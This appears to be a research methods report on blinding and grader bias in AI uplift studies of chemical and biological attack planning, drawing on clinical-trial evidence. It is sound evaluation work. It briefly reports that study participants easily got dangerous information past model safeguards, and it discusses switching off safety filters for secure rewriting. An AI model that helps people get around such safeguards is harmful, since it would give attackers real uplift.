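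Sackett (2004) gave an example from one of the first trials of aspirin for preventing strokes. Patients received one of four regimens of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, so clinicians guessing at random would have been right 25% of the time. According to *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021), the clinicians had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin was in fact the more effective drug. The guesses reflected the clinicians' expectations and the patients' health, and provided little evidence of whether the pills had revealed which treatment patients were taking.

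The 2001 version of CONSORT included an item on how researchers evaluated the success of blinding, if they had done so. The 2010 version dropped it, citing a lack of empirical evidence for the practice and theoretical doubts about the validity of any such assessment. The 30-item *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has since replaced the 2010 version. Under the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), researchers who say their assessors were blinded should describe the mechanism, how similar the treatments were in features such as appearance and taste, and how they masked any differences. This information covers how researchers hid the treatment but not what the assessors came to believe. Uplift researchers who applied the same advice to their graders would report how similar the two arms' plans were in length, layout and vocabulary.

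### The reply from researchers who still ask

Webster and colleagues accept that guesses can mislead but think CONSORT was too quick to give up on asking for them. In their view, even mistaken hunches like those of the stroke clinicians can bias the comparison if they are spread unevenly across the arms. Evenly spread hunches can't, so researchers learn something by asking in either case.

Their strongest example is a trial of vitamin C for colds, in which the vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet. Vitamin C seemed to work, but the researchers found no benefit among participants who had not worked out which treatment they were taking. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people whose colds passed quickly may have guessed "vitamin C" for that reason, and excluding them would then remove part of any real effect. Still, the difference in taste is an independent reason to doubt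 the blinding, and without the guesses nobody could have examined whether unblinding affected the results.

Some fields have kept the practice. *Drug-Free Noninvasive Thermal Nerve Block*, a study of sham devices for headache treatment, used the five-point question after each treatment session, as the International Headache Society's guidelines for device trials recommend. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised survey on blinding within two trials of a fertility procedure.

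Webster and colleagues also recommend asking people the reasons for their guesses. A patient who guesses "antidepressant" because of a dry mouth has recognised a side effect, while one who guesses it because of a better mood may have recognised the benefit. A grader's equivalent reasons would be that an answer "reads like a chatbot" and that it "is too good for a novice".

In clinical trials, Petroff and colleagues would ask patients to guess their arm soon after treatment starts, before the effects become noticeable. Uplift studies can't do the same with graders, who encounter a plan's style and quality together in the same text. Sackett's objection is therefore harder to avoid here than in a drug trial. Senn's defence of unblinding through efficacy is also weaker, because a grader who guesses the arm from a strong opening section can still let that belief affect the scores for the rest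 of the plan.

### When and how to ask graders

Graders should guess the arm only after their scores are final. Asking them earlier can create the belief effect that the study is designed to avoid, which would damage the main result. Asking afterward distorts only the guesses. A grader who has just given a plan nine out of ten may conclude that a model must have helped, so the guesses will partly reflect the scores and overstate what the grader suspected while scoring.

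Asking graders to guess the arm after each plan would prompt them to look for AI in all the later ones. Kolahi and colleagues raise the same concern about repeated questioning in clinical trials. It is safer to wait until a grader has scored every plan, then show the plans again in a new random order, without the scores, and collect one guess for each. At three minutes a plan, 40 plans would take two hours. The grader will by then have seen the whole set and may recognise patterns that were not visible at the start, so these guesses will probably overstate what the grader knew when scoring the early plans. A team could estimate the size of the overstatement by asking a random half of its graders to guess immediately after scoring each of their last few plans.

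The team should not tell graders in advance that it will ask them to guess the arm. It can instead tell them that they will answer some questions about the grading afterwards, which is honest and reveals less. Graders who return for a second study will expect the question, which is a reason to record who has answered it before.

A workable form has three parts:

1. The grader chooses one of five answers: strongly believe that the writer had a model, somewhat believe it, don't know, somewhat believe that the writer did not, strongly believe that the writer did not.
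2. Anyone who answers "don't know" then picks the likelier arm.
3. The grader gives the main reason in a sentence and ticks what contributed to it: wording, layout, length, accuracy or completeness, resemblance to other plans, a leftover trace of the chat, or information from outside the text.

Researchers should tell graders in the instructions that many careful graders form an impression of which arm a plan came from, and that a guess will not count against them. Researchers should also specify whether the arms are equal in size, because a grader who doesn't know this may guess "model" too often or too rarely for reasons unrelated to the plans.

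### A separate panel that only guesses

Kolahi and colleagues describe a check done before a trial starts, in which volunteers outside the trial try to tell the active preparation from the placebo. The equivalent in an uplift study is a panel that reads a sample of the plans and guesses which arm each came from, without scoring them.

Asking a separate panel to guess the arm can't prime the graders, and it can be done before grading begins. If the panel separates the arms easily, the team still has time to remove dates, leftover chat phrases or other leaks. The panel should include people who often write with language models, because Russell and colleagues found that freelancers who do so notice much more than other readers. If even they do no better than chance on a large sample, the graders are unlikely to have done better. If they succeed, the text can reveal the arm, but busy experts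 who were thinking about chemistry may not have noticed, so only the graders' own guesses can measure how much unblinding occurred.

The main practical obstacle is that panel members would need the same clearance as the graders to read the sensitive plans, and few people with that clearance write with chatbots every day.

### Many guesses from a few graders

In a drug trial, each patient guesses once, so a hundred guesses come from a hundred people. In an uplift study, a hundred guesses might come from five graders. Guesses by the same grader are correlated, because a grader who assumes that every tidy plan came from a chatbot will apply that assumption to each guess.

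The ordinary interval for Bang's index does not account for correlation among guesses by the same grader. Suppose the 50 model-arm guesses in the worked example came from five graders with ten plans each, and each grader's guesses had a correlation of 0.1. The 50 guesses would then carry about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the interval around 0.40 would widen from 0.18–0.62 to about 0.09–0.71.

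As with the freelancers' majority vote, a combined figure can hide differences between individuals. If four graders are right 52% of the time and the fifth 92%, the average is 60%, the same as in the worked example. Teams should therefore report each grader's guesses separately and check whether accuracy rises from the first plans a grader reads to the last.

To test whether the graders did better than chance, a team can keep their guesses fixed, repeat the study's random assignment thousands of times, and count how often a new assignment fits the guesses at least as well as the real one. This accounts for a grader's habits and for several graders reading the same plan, because neither changes when the arms are reassigned. A crossover group like Amazon's needs separate treatment because all its second-day plans were model-assisted and the order of the two conditions was not randomized.

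The check will be of little use in small studies. Suppose 20% of answers are "don't know" and graders can't recognize the arm. With ten plans per arm and one guess per plan, the interval for each Bang index extends about 0.55 on either side of zero, which is too wide to distinguish no recognition from substantial recognition. With 350 plans per arm, roughly the size of Amazon's study, the margin shrinks to about 0.09, without accounting for repeated guesses by the same grader. A small study can collect more guesses by having more people read each plan, but those guesses all concern the same few texts.

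### Telling style from quality

Graders' stated reasons are the simplest evidence of whether they reacted to style or to quality, but they are not fully reliable. In experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, readers relied on features that did not indicate the text's source. In the heart trial by Petroff and colleagues, patients sometimes presented guesses as certain. Reasons are most useful when they point to something the team can verify, such as a pasted chat phrase or a date.

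The score gap between the arms limits how much of the graders' recognition quality could explain. If the arms' scores differ by d standard deviations, a grader who guesses from quality alone is right at most Φ(d/2) of the time, by the formula used earlier for single texts. The average of the two Bang indices can therefore be no higher than 2Φ(d/2) − 1, which is 0.08 for a score gap of 0.2 standard deviations, 0.16 for 0.4 and 0.31 for 0.8. In the worked example the average of 0.40 and −0.08 is 0.16, so a real quality gap of 0.4 standard deviations could account for all the recognition. If the measured gap were only 0.1, most of the recognition would have to come from style or a leak.

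This limit is rough. It is too generous if graders raised the scores of plans they recognised, since that inflates the measured gap, and too strict if graders notice qualities that the rubric misses. To address part of this problem, the team also takes plans that other graders scored equally and checks whether the guesses still differ by arm. If graders guess "model" for 60% of the model-arm plans and 40% of the control plans in this set, the quality that the other graders measured can't explain the difference. But the other graders read the same text and may have reacted to the same style.

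A panel can separate the effects of writing style and content more cleanly because the team can change what the panel reads. One group could see the plans with the technical details blanked out, leaving sentence structure, connectives and layout. Another could see only a list of each plan's steps, typed by staff in a fixed form. If only the first group guesses well, the writing reveals the arm, and if only the second does, the content reveals it. Blanked texts might also be safe to show to people without clearance, if a specialist first confirms that nothing hazardous remains. That would make it much easier to recruit readers who know how chatbots write.

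A team should choose its main index before it sees any guesses, as Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise for clinical trials. It should also publish the counts of guesses for each arm, so that others can recompute the indices or apply a different one.

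## How much unblinding can bias the measured uplift

Graders' guesses about the study arm show how far their beliefs differed between the arms. To estimate the bias, a study team also needs to know how many points those beliefs added to or subtracted from the scores.

### From guesses to points

Let b be how many points higher a grader scores a text when they believe it came from the model arm than when they believe it came from the control arm. If graders mark down suspected AI help, b is negative. Suppose that a grader who answers "don't know" gives a score halfway between those two scores.

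In the last section's example, graders answered "model" for 60% of the model-arm plans and "don't know" for 20%. Counting "don't know" as half of b, these beliefs added 0.60b + 0.10b = 0.70b to the model arm's average, compared with the average if graders had believed every plan was unaided. For the control plans, the shares were 44% and 20%, which added 0.54b. The measured uplift is the difference between the two averages, so most of the belief effect cancels and 0.16b remains.

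The two Bang indices contain everything this calculation needs. In the model arm, the share of "model" answers plus half the share of "don't know" answers equals (1 + index)/2. In the control arm, where "model" is the wrong answer, the same sum equals (1 − index)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

bias = b × (model-arm index + control-arm index) / 2.

The example's indices of 0.40 and −0.08 average 0.16. If b is 0.8 points on an 11-point scale, the bias is about 0.13 points. The interval for the sum of the indices ran from −0.01 to 0.65, so with the same b the bias could be between about zero and 0.26 points.

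The average of the two indices can't exceed 1, so the bias can't exceed b even if every grader knows the arm of every plan. If graders usually guess the wrong arm, the average is negative and the bias changes sign. Graders who think AI help improves a plan would then give more of the extra points to the control arm.

The formula applies to differences between averages, not to ratios like those Anthropic reported for its 2025 trial. Suppose unbiased grading would give the model arm an average of 20% and the control arm 10%. If the graders guess as in the example and b is 5 percentage points, they would report 23.5% and 12.7%. The difference grows from 10 to 10.8 points, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.85, because the extra credit raises the control arm's smaller average by a larger proportion.

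### What the formula assumes

If graders answer "don't know" equally often in both arms, as in the example, the effect of that answer cancels wherever it is placed on the scale. Treating it as halfway becomes an important assumption only when graders give the answer much more often in one arm than the other.

A more serious assumption is that b is the same for every grader. Suppose half the graders can't tell the arms apart and ignore their suspicions, while the other half have an average index of 0.32 and a b of 1.6. The panel's averages are still 0.16 and 0.8, so the formula still gives 0.13 points. But the true bias is half of 0.32 × 1.6, or 0.26 points, because the graders who recognise AI text are also the ones who react to it. A team that has an estimate of b for each grader can guard against this by calculating each grader's bias separately.

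The formula also treats a grader's guess about the study arm as a certainty and assumes the grader already held that guess while scoring. Both simplifications tend to exaggerate the bias, because suspecting the arm should sway a grader less than being told it, and graders may base some guesses on the scores they gave.

The formula does not include style preference. If this preference adds 0.3 points to the model arm's average, the total bias is 0.3 points higher than the formula gives.

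### Comparing the bias with Amazon's threshold

How much a bias of 0.13 points matters depends on the rule that turns scores into a decision. Under the rule they published for the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues count a difference as material uplift if it is at least 10% of the metric's range and statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The 10% threshold is one point on an 11-point scale, or ten percentage points on a likelihood estimate.

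A metric has to meet both conditions in two comparisons. The generative comparison covers plans written from scratch, and the revisionist comparison covers the crossover group's revisions of their first-day plans. One metric that meets the conditions in both comparisons is enough for a finding of material uplift.

Belief alone would produce a one-point gap with the example's indices only if b were 6.25 points, more than half the scale. The table applies the formula to that example and to readers from the recognition experiments described earlier. Those readers always had to choose, so the average of their two indices is twice their average recognition rate minus 1.

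| Readers | Average of the two indices | Bias if b = 0.8 | b that would create a one-point gap by itself | Real gap that would measure as one point if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data specialists, GPT-4.1 plans | −0.19 | −0.15 | −5.3 | 1.15 |
| Freelancers who rarely or never wrote with models | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20 (impossible) | 0.96 |
| The worked example | 0.16 | 0.13 | 6.3 | 0.87 |
| Urologists, GPT-5.5 abstracts | 0.19 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 0.85 |
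| Freelancers who often wrote with models | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.1 | 0.29 |

With most of these readers as graders, unblinding changes whether the uplift counts as material only when the real gap is already close to one point. With graders as perceptive as the experienced freelancers, however, a real gap of 0.29 points would look like material uplift. If such graders instead deducted 0.8 points for suspected AI help, a real gap of 1.7 points would be measured as just under one point.

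Graders' beliefs about which arm a plan came from can hide real uplift by pulling a metric below the threshold in just one comparison, but they can create a false pass only by lifting the same metric above it in both. Passing twice is still weaker confirmation than two independent passes would be, because both comparisons use the crossover group's first-day plans as controls. If graders mark those plans down for looking unaided, the measured uplift increases in both comparisons.

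The rule that one metric is enough works in the other direction. If experts scored each of the five stages of a chemical or biological plan on every metric that Gupta and colleagues list, and also scored the plan as a whole, each plan would have 29 metrics. A grader's belief about the study arm could push all of them the same way, and the result under the rule depends on whichever metric came out highest.

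In groups of this size, the significance test may be the harder condition to meet. The chemical domain has 45 plans in the treatment-only group and 92 first-day plans from the other two groups. Assuming that scores have a standard deviation of two points and that the correction covers 29 tests, a generative difference needs to be about 1.1 points to be significant. This calculation is only an approximation, because Gupta and colleagues used a rank test. Still, a bias of 0.13 points could decide whether a difference is significant even when it is safely above one point.

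Graders' beliefs about AI use can bias another of the framework's criteria more. To judge whether the model makes plans reliable, Gupta and colleagues compare the average likelihood of success that experts gave to model-assisted plans with the success rate of real plots in historical databases. This comparison doesn't subtract a control arm, so none of the bias cancels, and beliefs like those in the worked example would shift the average by 0.70b rather than 0.16b. In the biological domain, one of the two averages was 2.6% against a threshold of 4%. A penalty of two percentage points for suspected AI help could have been enough to keep it below the threshold. The biological plans would have failed the criterion anyway, because the other average was 7% against a threshold of 26%.

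### What clinical trials show about unblinded assessors

Medicine has the best evidence on how large b might be, because some trials have had the same outcome assessed both by people who knew the treatment and by people who did not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from each set of assessors. The odds ratio is the odds of a bad result in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.

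The odds ratios from unblinded assessors were on average 0.64 times those from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerated the treatment effect by 36%. At that average, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 under blinded assessment would appear to have one of about 0.51. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. Graders who were impressed by AI in general would likewise raise the scores of both arms, and only the difference between the two increases would appear as uplift.

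Agreement between blinded and unblinded assessors was a poor indicator of the bias. In the 12 trials with the data, they agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients, or two to three per trial, would have removed the bias.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) applied the same design to outcomes such as the time until a disease gets worse. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) gives the result for trials with a standard comparison as a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%.

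Rubric scores are most like the scales doctors use to measure pain or depression. For such subjective outcomes, *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports a within-trial estimate that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.2 standard deviations (0.1 to 0.4). *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews put the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, but a percentage depends on the size of the real effect. An extra 0.2 standard deviations is a 100% exaggeration of a real effect of 0.2 but only a 25% exaggeration of a real effect of 0.8.

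### Why the largest study found no average difference

Most research on this question compares trials of the same treatment with and without blinded assessors. The MetaBLIND project, reported in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), did this using 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials on one question, covering 1,153 trials. For assessors of subjective outcomes, it had 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials. The odds ratios from unblinded trials were on average 1.01 times those from blinded trials (0.86 to 1.18), which is almost no difference. The difference was no larger for outcomes that required more judgement.

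On measurement scales, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.26), where a negative number would mean that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. The interval barely includes the exaggeration of 0.2 standard deviations in the within-trial evidence, so the two designs don't clearly contradict each other. They conflict more on yes-or-no outcomes, where the MetaBLIND interval excludes an average exaggeration of 36%.

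The designs differ mainly in what they hold constant. When two assessors rate the same patients in the same trial, the treatment, the patients and the quality of the trial are identical. Trials in a meta-analysis share a treatment and a clinical question but can differ in everything else. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequately concealing allocation. Moustgaard and colleagues would expect such differences to exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding, but they also describe one that could mask it. Trials run under everyday conditions may lack blinding and also find smaller benefits, which would offset any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding.

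MetaBLIND mentions another possible reason for its result. Assessors can lose their blinding during a trial, which shrinks the apparent difference between blinded and unblinded trials. The paper sorted trials by whether the researchers had blinded the assessors, not by what the assessors believed. If "blinded" graders in an uplift study can tell which arm produced half the plans, comparing their study with an unblinded one will understate how much knowing the arm changes scores.

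Within-trial comparisons also have weaknesses. None of the 21 trials in the 2012 review was free of all five confounders that the reviewers had listed in advance. In one trial of a cosmetic filler, a clinician inspected patients' faces in person, while the blinded evaluators saw photographs. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be unusual. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits as low in certainty for between-trial comparisons and moderate for within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes.

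The effect of unblinding may also depend on the type of outcome. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no average effect of assessor blinding on estimates of harm from medicines (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.07). This may be because assessors who hope a drug works don't have a similar preference about its side effects.

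### What carries over to graders of written plans

The within-trial figures can serve as a rough guide to b, though not to the bias itself. An unblinded assessor knows every patient's treatment, so the average index is 1 and the bias equals b. If plan scores had a standard deviation of two points on the 11-point scale, an exaggeration of 0.2 standard deviations would make b 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The illustrative value used above, 0.8, is at the top of that range. With the worked example's guesses, a b of 0.4 gives a bias of only 0.06 points.

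Several differences make even this rough translation doubtful. Unblinded assessors in clinical trials are often the clinicians who gave the treatment and may want it to succeed. A grader of attack plans reads an anonymous text and has no patient they want to see recover, which would suggest a smaller b. But scoring a plan leaves more room for the grader's beliefs to affect the result than judging whether a wound has closed does, which would suggest a larger b.

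The direction of the bias may also differ between trials. In the 2012 review, the ratios for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and one trial apparently had a reversed bias. It compared a new pill for an eye infection with an infusion of essentially the same drug, and the unblinded assessors favoured the infusion, which was the established treatment. Graders who regard chatbots as unreliable could similarly favour the arm without AI. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor, because it combines neutral assessors with strongly predisposed ones and can't predict the bias in any one trial. Subtracting 0.2 standard deviations from a measured uplift would go against this advice.

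### Why adjusting for the guess misleads

If a team adds graders' arm guesses to its statistical model to compare plans that received the same guess, it removes part of the uplift it set out to measure, because graders base their guesses partly on a plan's quality. The adjustment would work if the guesses reflected only layout, vocabulary and other features unrelated to quality.

Suppose that good plans deserve 7 points and poor ones 4, and that 70% of the model arm's plans are good, compared with 30% of the control arm's. The real uplift is then 1.2 points. Suppose also that the writing style doesn't reveal the arm, that graders' beliefs about the arm don't affect their scores, and that graders guess "model" for 80% of the good plans and 20% of the poor ones.

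Among the plans that graders guessed were from the model arm, 90% of those actually from the model arm are good, compared with 63% of those from the control arm. This difference is worth 0.81 points, and the plans guessed "control" give the same figure. Adjusting for the graders' guesses therefore gives an uplift of 0.81 points, although the unadjusted 1.2 was correct. Under Amazon's rule, the adjustment would move the gap from above the one-point threshold to below it.

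Adjusting for graders' guesses can also produce a false effect. Suppose half the plans in each arm are good, so that the real uplift is zero, and graders respond to both style and quality. They guess "model" for 90% of the good plans and 50% of the poor plans in the model arm, and for 50% of the good plans and 10% of the poor plans in the control arm. Control plans guessed as "model" are usually good, while many poor plans in the model arm get the same guess because of their style alone. Among plans with the same guess, the control arm therefore scores 0.57 points higher, and the adjusted analysis wrongly suggests that the model made plans worse. If graders instead associated AI with poor plans, the adjusted analysis would show uplift that doesn't exist.

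Dropping the plans whose study arm graders guessed correctly, or keeping only those for which they answered "don't know", has the same flaw, because both methods select plans by something that depends on quality. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* says that no analytical technique can reliably correct for bias introduced by knowledge of the treatment. Researchers can still work out how large the bias would have to be to matter.

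### Asking how large b must be to change the conclusion

A tipping-point analysis starts from the conclusion and calculates the value of b that would overturn it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did something similar when they counted how many patients' results would have to change to cancel the bias. In an uplift study, let G be the measured gap, T the threshold and A the average of the two Bang indices. The real gap is G minus b × A, and it equals the threshold when

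b = (G − T) / A.

The table shows this tipping point for a one-point threshold, first with the guesses from the worked example and then with guesses as accurate as the experienced freelancers'.

| Measured gap | Verdict under a one-point threshold | Tipping point, A = 0.16 | Tipping point, A = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | Pass | 3.1 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 points | Pass | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 points | Fail | −0.63 | −0.11 |
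| 0.4 points | Fail | −3.8 | −0.67 |

Under the worked example's guesses, a measured gap of 1.5 points is safe. The real gap would fall below the threshold only if graders added about three points to answers they believed came from the model arm, which is implausible. A measured gap of 1.1 points is not safe, because this bias, b, would only need to exceed 0.63 points, which is within the rough range of 0.2 to 0.8 taken from the clinical trials. If graders guess the arm very accurately, even a gap of 1.5 points is safe only if b is below 0.56.

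A study that didn't collect arm guesses can set A to 1, assuming that every grader knew every arm. The tipping point is then the distance between the measured gap and the threshold. If the result holds under this assumption, arm guesses aren't needed to defend it, at least against belief effects that are the same for every plan. Otherwise, the result may still be right, but the study can't show that its blinding protected it.

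To test statistical significance as well, the team can choose a value of b, subtract it from every score whose grader guessed "model", subtract half of it where the grader answered "don't know", and rerun the planned tests. It repeats this for a range of values and reports those at which statistical significance changes. Unlike the adjustment in the last section, this procedure doesn't estimate b from the data, so it can't mistake the effect of quality on scores for the effect of graders' beliefs. It still assumes that graders' guesses match what they believed while scoring.

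A team should choose its plausible range for b before seeing the scores, ideally from a label experiment like the one described earlier. Without such an experiment, the team has to argue for its range, and readers can disagree. Publishing the tipping point lets readers apply their own range.

A few different scores can change the verdict of a small study. With ten plans per arm, regrading one of the model arm's plans from 7 to 5 lowers that arm's average by 0.2 points. In a study of that size, the team could list the plans that decide the verdict and ask new graders to score them.

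### Inflated uplift and hidden uplift

A positive b inflates uplift and can lead a developer to add safeguards that the model doesn't need. In the Amazon study, only the radiological domain reached the threshold, and Gupta and colleagues describe its result as slightly above it. Amazon responded by adding training data aimed at the weaknesses the study had found and updating its content moderation. If graders gave even a fraction of a point extra for suspected AI help, the result might have fallen below the threshold without that bias. Extra safeguards cost money and can make a model refuse legitimate questions from, for example, hospital physicists.

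Follow-up tests might not expose such an error. Amazon reports that the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds. But when a model refuses more requests, participants write more of the plan themselves, so graders would recognise fewer plans as AI-assisted and add fewer undeserved points. This would account for part of the fall in measured uplift, and the safeguards would look more effective than they were.

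A negative b hides uplift. That mistake is harder to discover, because a developer that finds material uplift will investigate, add safeguards and retest, while one that finds none has little reason to test again. In the chemical domain, the model's help with the operational side of existing plans fell just short of the threshold. If graders had marked down plans that read like a chatbot's work, the real improvement could have been above it.

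Graders' beliefs about the study arm can hide uplift even if the effects on scores cancel on average, because these effects spread the scores out and make a real difference less likely to pass a strict significance test.

Gupta and colleagues already mark results that fall just below the threshold. A team could widen that category to include every result, above or below the threshold, whose tipping point lies within the plausible range of b, and then send those plans to new graders before deciding on safeguards. A team that worries more about missing uplift than about adding unnecessary safeguards could use a wider margin below the threshold than above it.

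## Rewriting all submissions in one style before grading

Once graders have read text they can recognise as AI-assisted, a study team can't reliably remove the effect from their scores. The team can try to remove the cues beforehand by rewriting every submission in one style, which is called style normalization. If that works, it reduces the effect of graders' style preferences as well as unblinding, because a grader who likes tidy prose will find both arms equally tidy.

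### From a template to a full rewrite

The least invasive option is a template that participants fill in themselves, like Amazon's form. Nobody edits the text afterwards, so it can't be improved by accident, but most cues other than layout remain.

A length limit removes more of the difference, but it only shortens the longer texts. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, a 100-word limit would have left most of the gap between the arms' notes, while a 40-word limit would have cut more than half of the model arm's average note, which was 92 words long. A minimum length would push control participants to pad their writing, which graders would also notice.

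In human copy-editing, an editor who doesn't know which arm each plan came from corrects the spelling, grammar and layout of every plan. It helps if the editor knows little chemistry, because they then can't correct the chemistry. At half an hour a plan, the roughly 700 plans in the Amazon study would take 350 hours, and every editor would need clearance to read them. Editors also differ in how much they change, so each should get an equal share of the plans from each arm.

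The most extensive option is to have a language model rewrite every submission from both arms. How much the model changes depends on the prompt. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which studied whether rewriting hides an author's native language, used three prompts ranging from light proofreading to a full edit for fluency. An uplift team could pilot a similar range on a few submissions and choose the lightest prompt that stops readers from telling the arms apart.

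### What happened when researchers normalized research proposals

The best-known precedent is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared research ideas from people and from a language model. In the study, 49 researchers in language technology each wrote one idea, and an AI system produced ideas on the same topics. The researchers and the system used the same seven-part template and worked example. A language model then converted all the ideas into one writing and formatting style, and 79 expert reviewers scored them blind. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

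In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The description of the test doesn't give the number of judgments. If there were 20, the 95% interval would run from about 27% to 73%. The description also omits the judges' accuracy on the original ideas, which might already have been at chance. Reviewers scored only the rewritten ideas, so the study can't show whether rewriting changed the scores.

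A lighter treatment worked less well. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) collected one human and three AI one-page proposals for each of eight physics and astronomy projects. All 32 had the same visual format and followed a template with four headed sections, at most five steps and fewer than 300 words for the method. GPT-4o corrected typos and grammar in the human proposals, with instructions to change the content as little as possible. The AI proposals kept their original wording.

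Four senior physicists and astronomers still recognised 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. The average of the two Bang indices is 0.51, about three times the 0.16 in the worked example. The reviewers said they recognised AI proposals by a very neat five-step structure, missing citations, timelines in round numbers and irrelevant tools, and human ones by specific references and insider jargon. Correcting grammar removes none of these cues. The template may have contributed to the five-step structure, because it allowed up to five steps and the models seem to have used all five.

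The reviewers gave the human and AI proposals almost identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Their beliefs about whether a human or an AI wrote each proposal may still have affected these scores, because they guessed this before scoring. Nobody knows how far apart the two groups would have been under perfect blinding.

Two newer language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified the source of all 32 proposals and scored the AI ones about one point higher than the human ones. The gap was the same in a variant where scoring came before judging origin. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems in uplift studies could give plans preliminary scores for human experts to check. A team that does this has a further reason to rewrite all plans in one style, although Liu and colleagues did not test whether rewriting removes the scoring gap.

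Amazon's study is the closest precedent among misuse studies. Its facilitators enforced a fixed form and narrative voice, but Gupta and colleagues do not describe using a model to rewrite submissions. Other teams may have rewritten plans without reporting that they did.

### The instruction to the rewriter

Si and colleagues published their full prompt, which is a useful starting point. They told the model to edit only wording and formatting, to replace informal phrases with vocabulary like the template's, and to keep every section, example and data source. They also told it to update any mention of Claude or Llama, two families of language models, to the latest version. That kept old ideas from looking dated, but it changed their content. In an uplift study, replacing a control participant's outdated method with a current one would give them help that the control arm is not supposed to get.

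An instruction for uplift studies should therefore tell the model to leave mistakes, gaps and contradictions alone, keep the steps in order, copy every quantity and name exactly, and express the same degree of certainty as the original. The target style should be plain, with short sentences and no display of expertise. *Style over Substance?* (2026) warns that simply asking a model to imitate a kind of writer can introduce stereotypes or alter the scientific content. In one of its example rewrites, meant to sound less confident, "is difficult" became "appears challenging", which shows how easily a change in style can become a change in meaning.

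The team should rewrite each plan in a separate conversation, so that details from a model-arm plan can't end up in a control plan. It should not tell the rewriter which arm a plan came from. It should also not use the model that participants used, because that model would probably change its own prose least and would add the same knowledge to the control plans. The team should fix the prompt, the model version and the settings before anyone scores a plan.

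### Checking the rewrites against the originals

Someone then has to compare each rewrite with its original. Si's team had the first author check every human idea for missing content. They disclose that he expected the AI ideas to do better, so he was a poor choice as the only checker. An uplift study should use checkers who don't know which arm a plan came from, don't score the plans, and read plans from both arms.

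Other studies offer designs to copy. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two people independently compared 40 abstracts with rewrites by two models and noted recurring habits. The rewrites were labelled A and B in random order, and one of the two people had no role in designing or analysing the study. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which examined how language models judge research ideas, people checked a random sample of 320 pairs of originals and rewrites to see whether the rewrites preserved the science. A sample is enough to estimate an error rate, but if a few plans can change a study's conclusion, every rewritten plan needs to be checked.

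Checkers mark anything the rewriter added, dropped, corrected or made more or less certain, and an editor restores the original content in the new style. For attack plans, at least one checker has to be a domain specialist, because a layperson won't notice that the rewriter has corrected a mistake.

### Failed rewrites

Some rewrites will fail because the model refuses, cuts the plan short or changes too much. The team needs a rule for these cases before it starts. A reasonable rule is to try once more with the same prompt and, if that fails, have a human editor rewrite the plan in the target style. Sending graders the original would make that plan conspicuous.

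Dropping plans whose rewrites failed is worse, because the failures are unlikely to be random. Suppose the rewriting model refuses the most detailed plans, which average 8 points and make up 20% of the model arm and 5% of the control arm. If the arms' true averages are 6.0 and 5.0, the remaining plans average 5.5 and 4.8, so dropping the refused plans lowers the measured uplift from 1.0 to about 0.7. The team should report the number of failures in each arm even if it repairs them all.

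Refusals may be uncommon. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards. But those participants asked for information piece by piece, while a model rewriting submissions receives a whole plan with an obvious purpose.

### Keeping hazardous text secure

Rewriting the submissions creates a second, possibly clearer copy of every plan. The safest arrangement is to run an openly available model on an offline computer that the study team controls, with no logs leaving the room. The team should limit access to people with the same clearance as the graders and set a date for deleting drafts.

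A commercial model may produce better rewrites, but the team would need the developer to agree on storage terms and to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Such arrangements are possible, since the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues ran without safety classifiers. A developer that runs its own uplift study can use an internal model under the same security as the rest of the study.

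### When the rewriter helps the control arm

A language model that rewrites well may also have more subject knowledge than the participants. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. When rewriting a novice's plan, the model may replace a wrong figure with the right one because the right one is the more likely next word.

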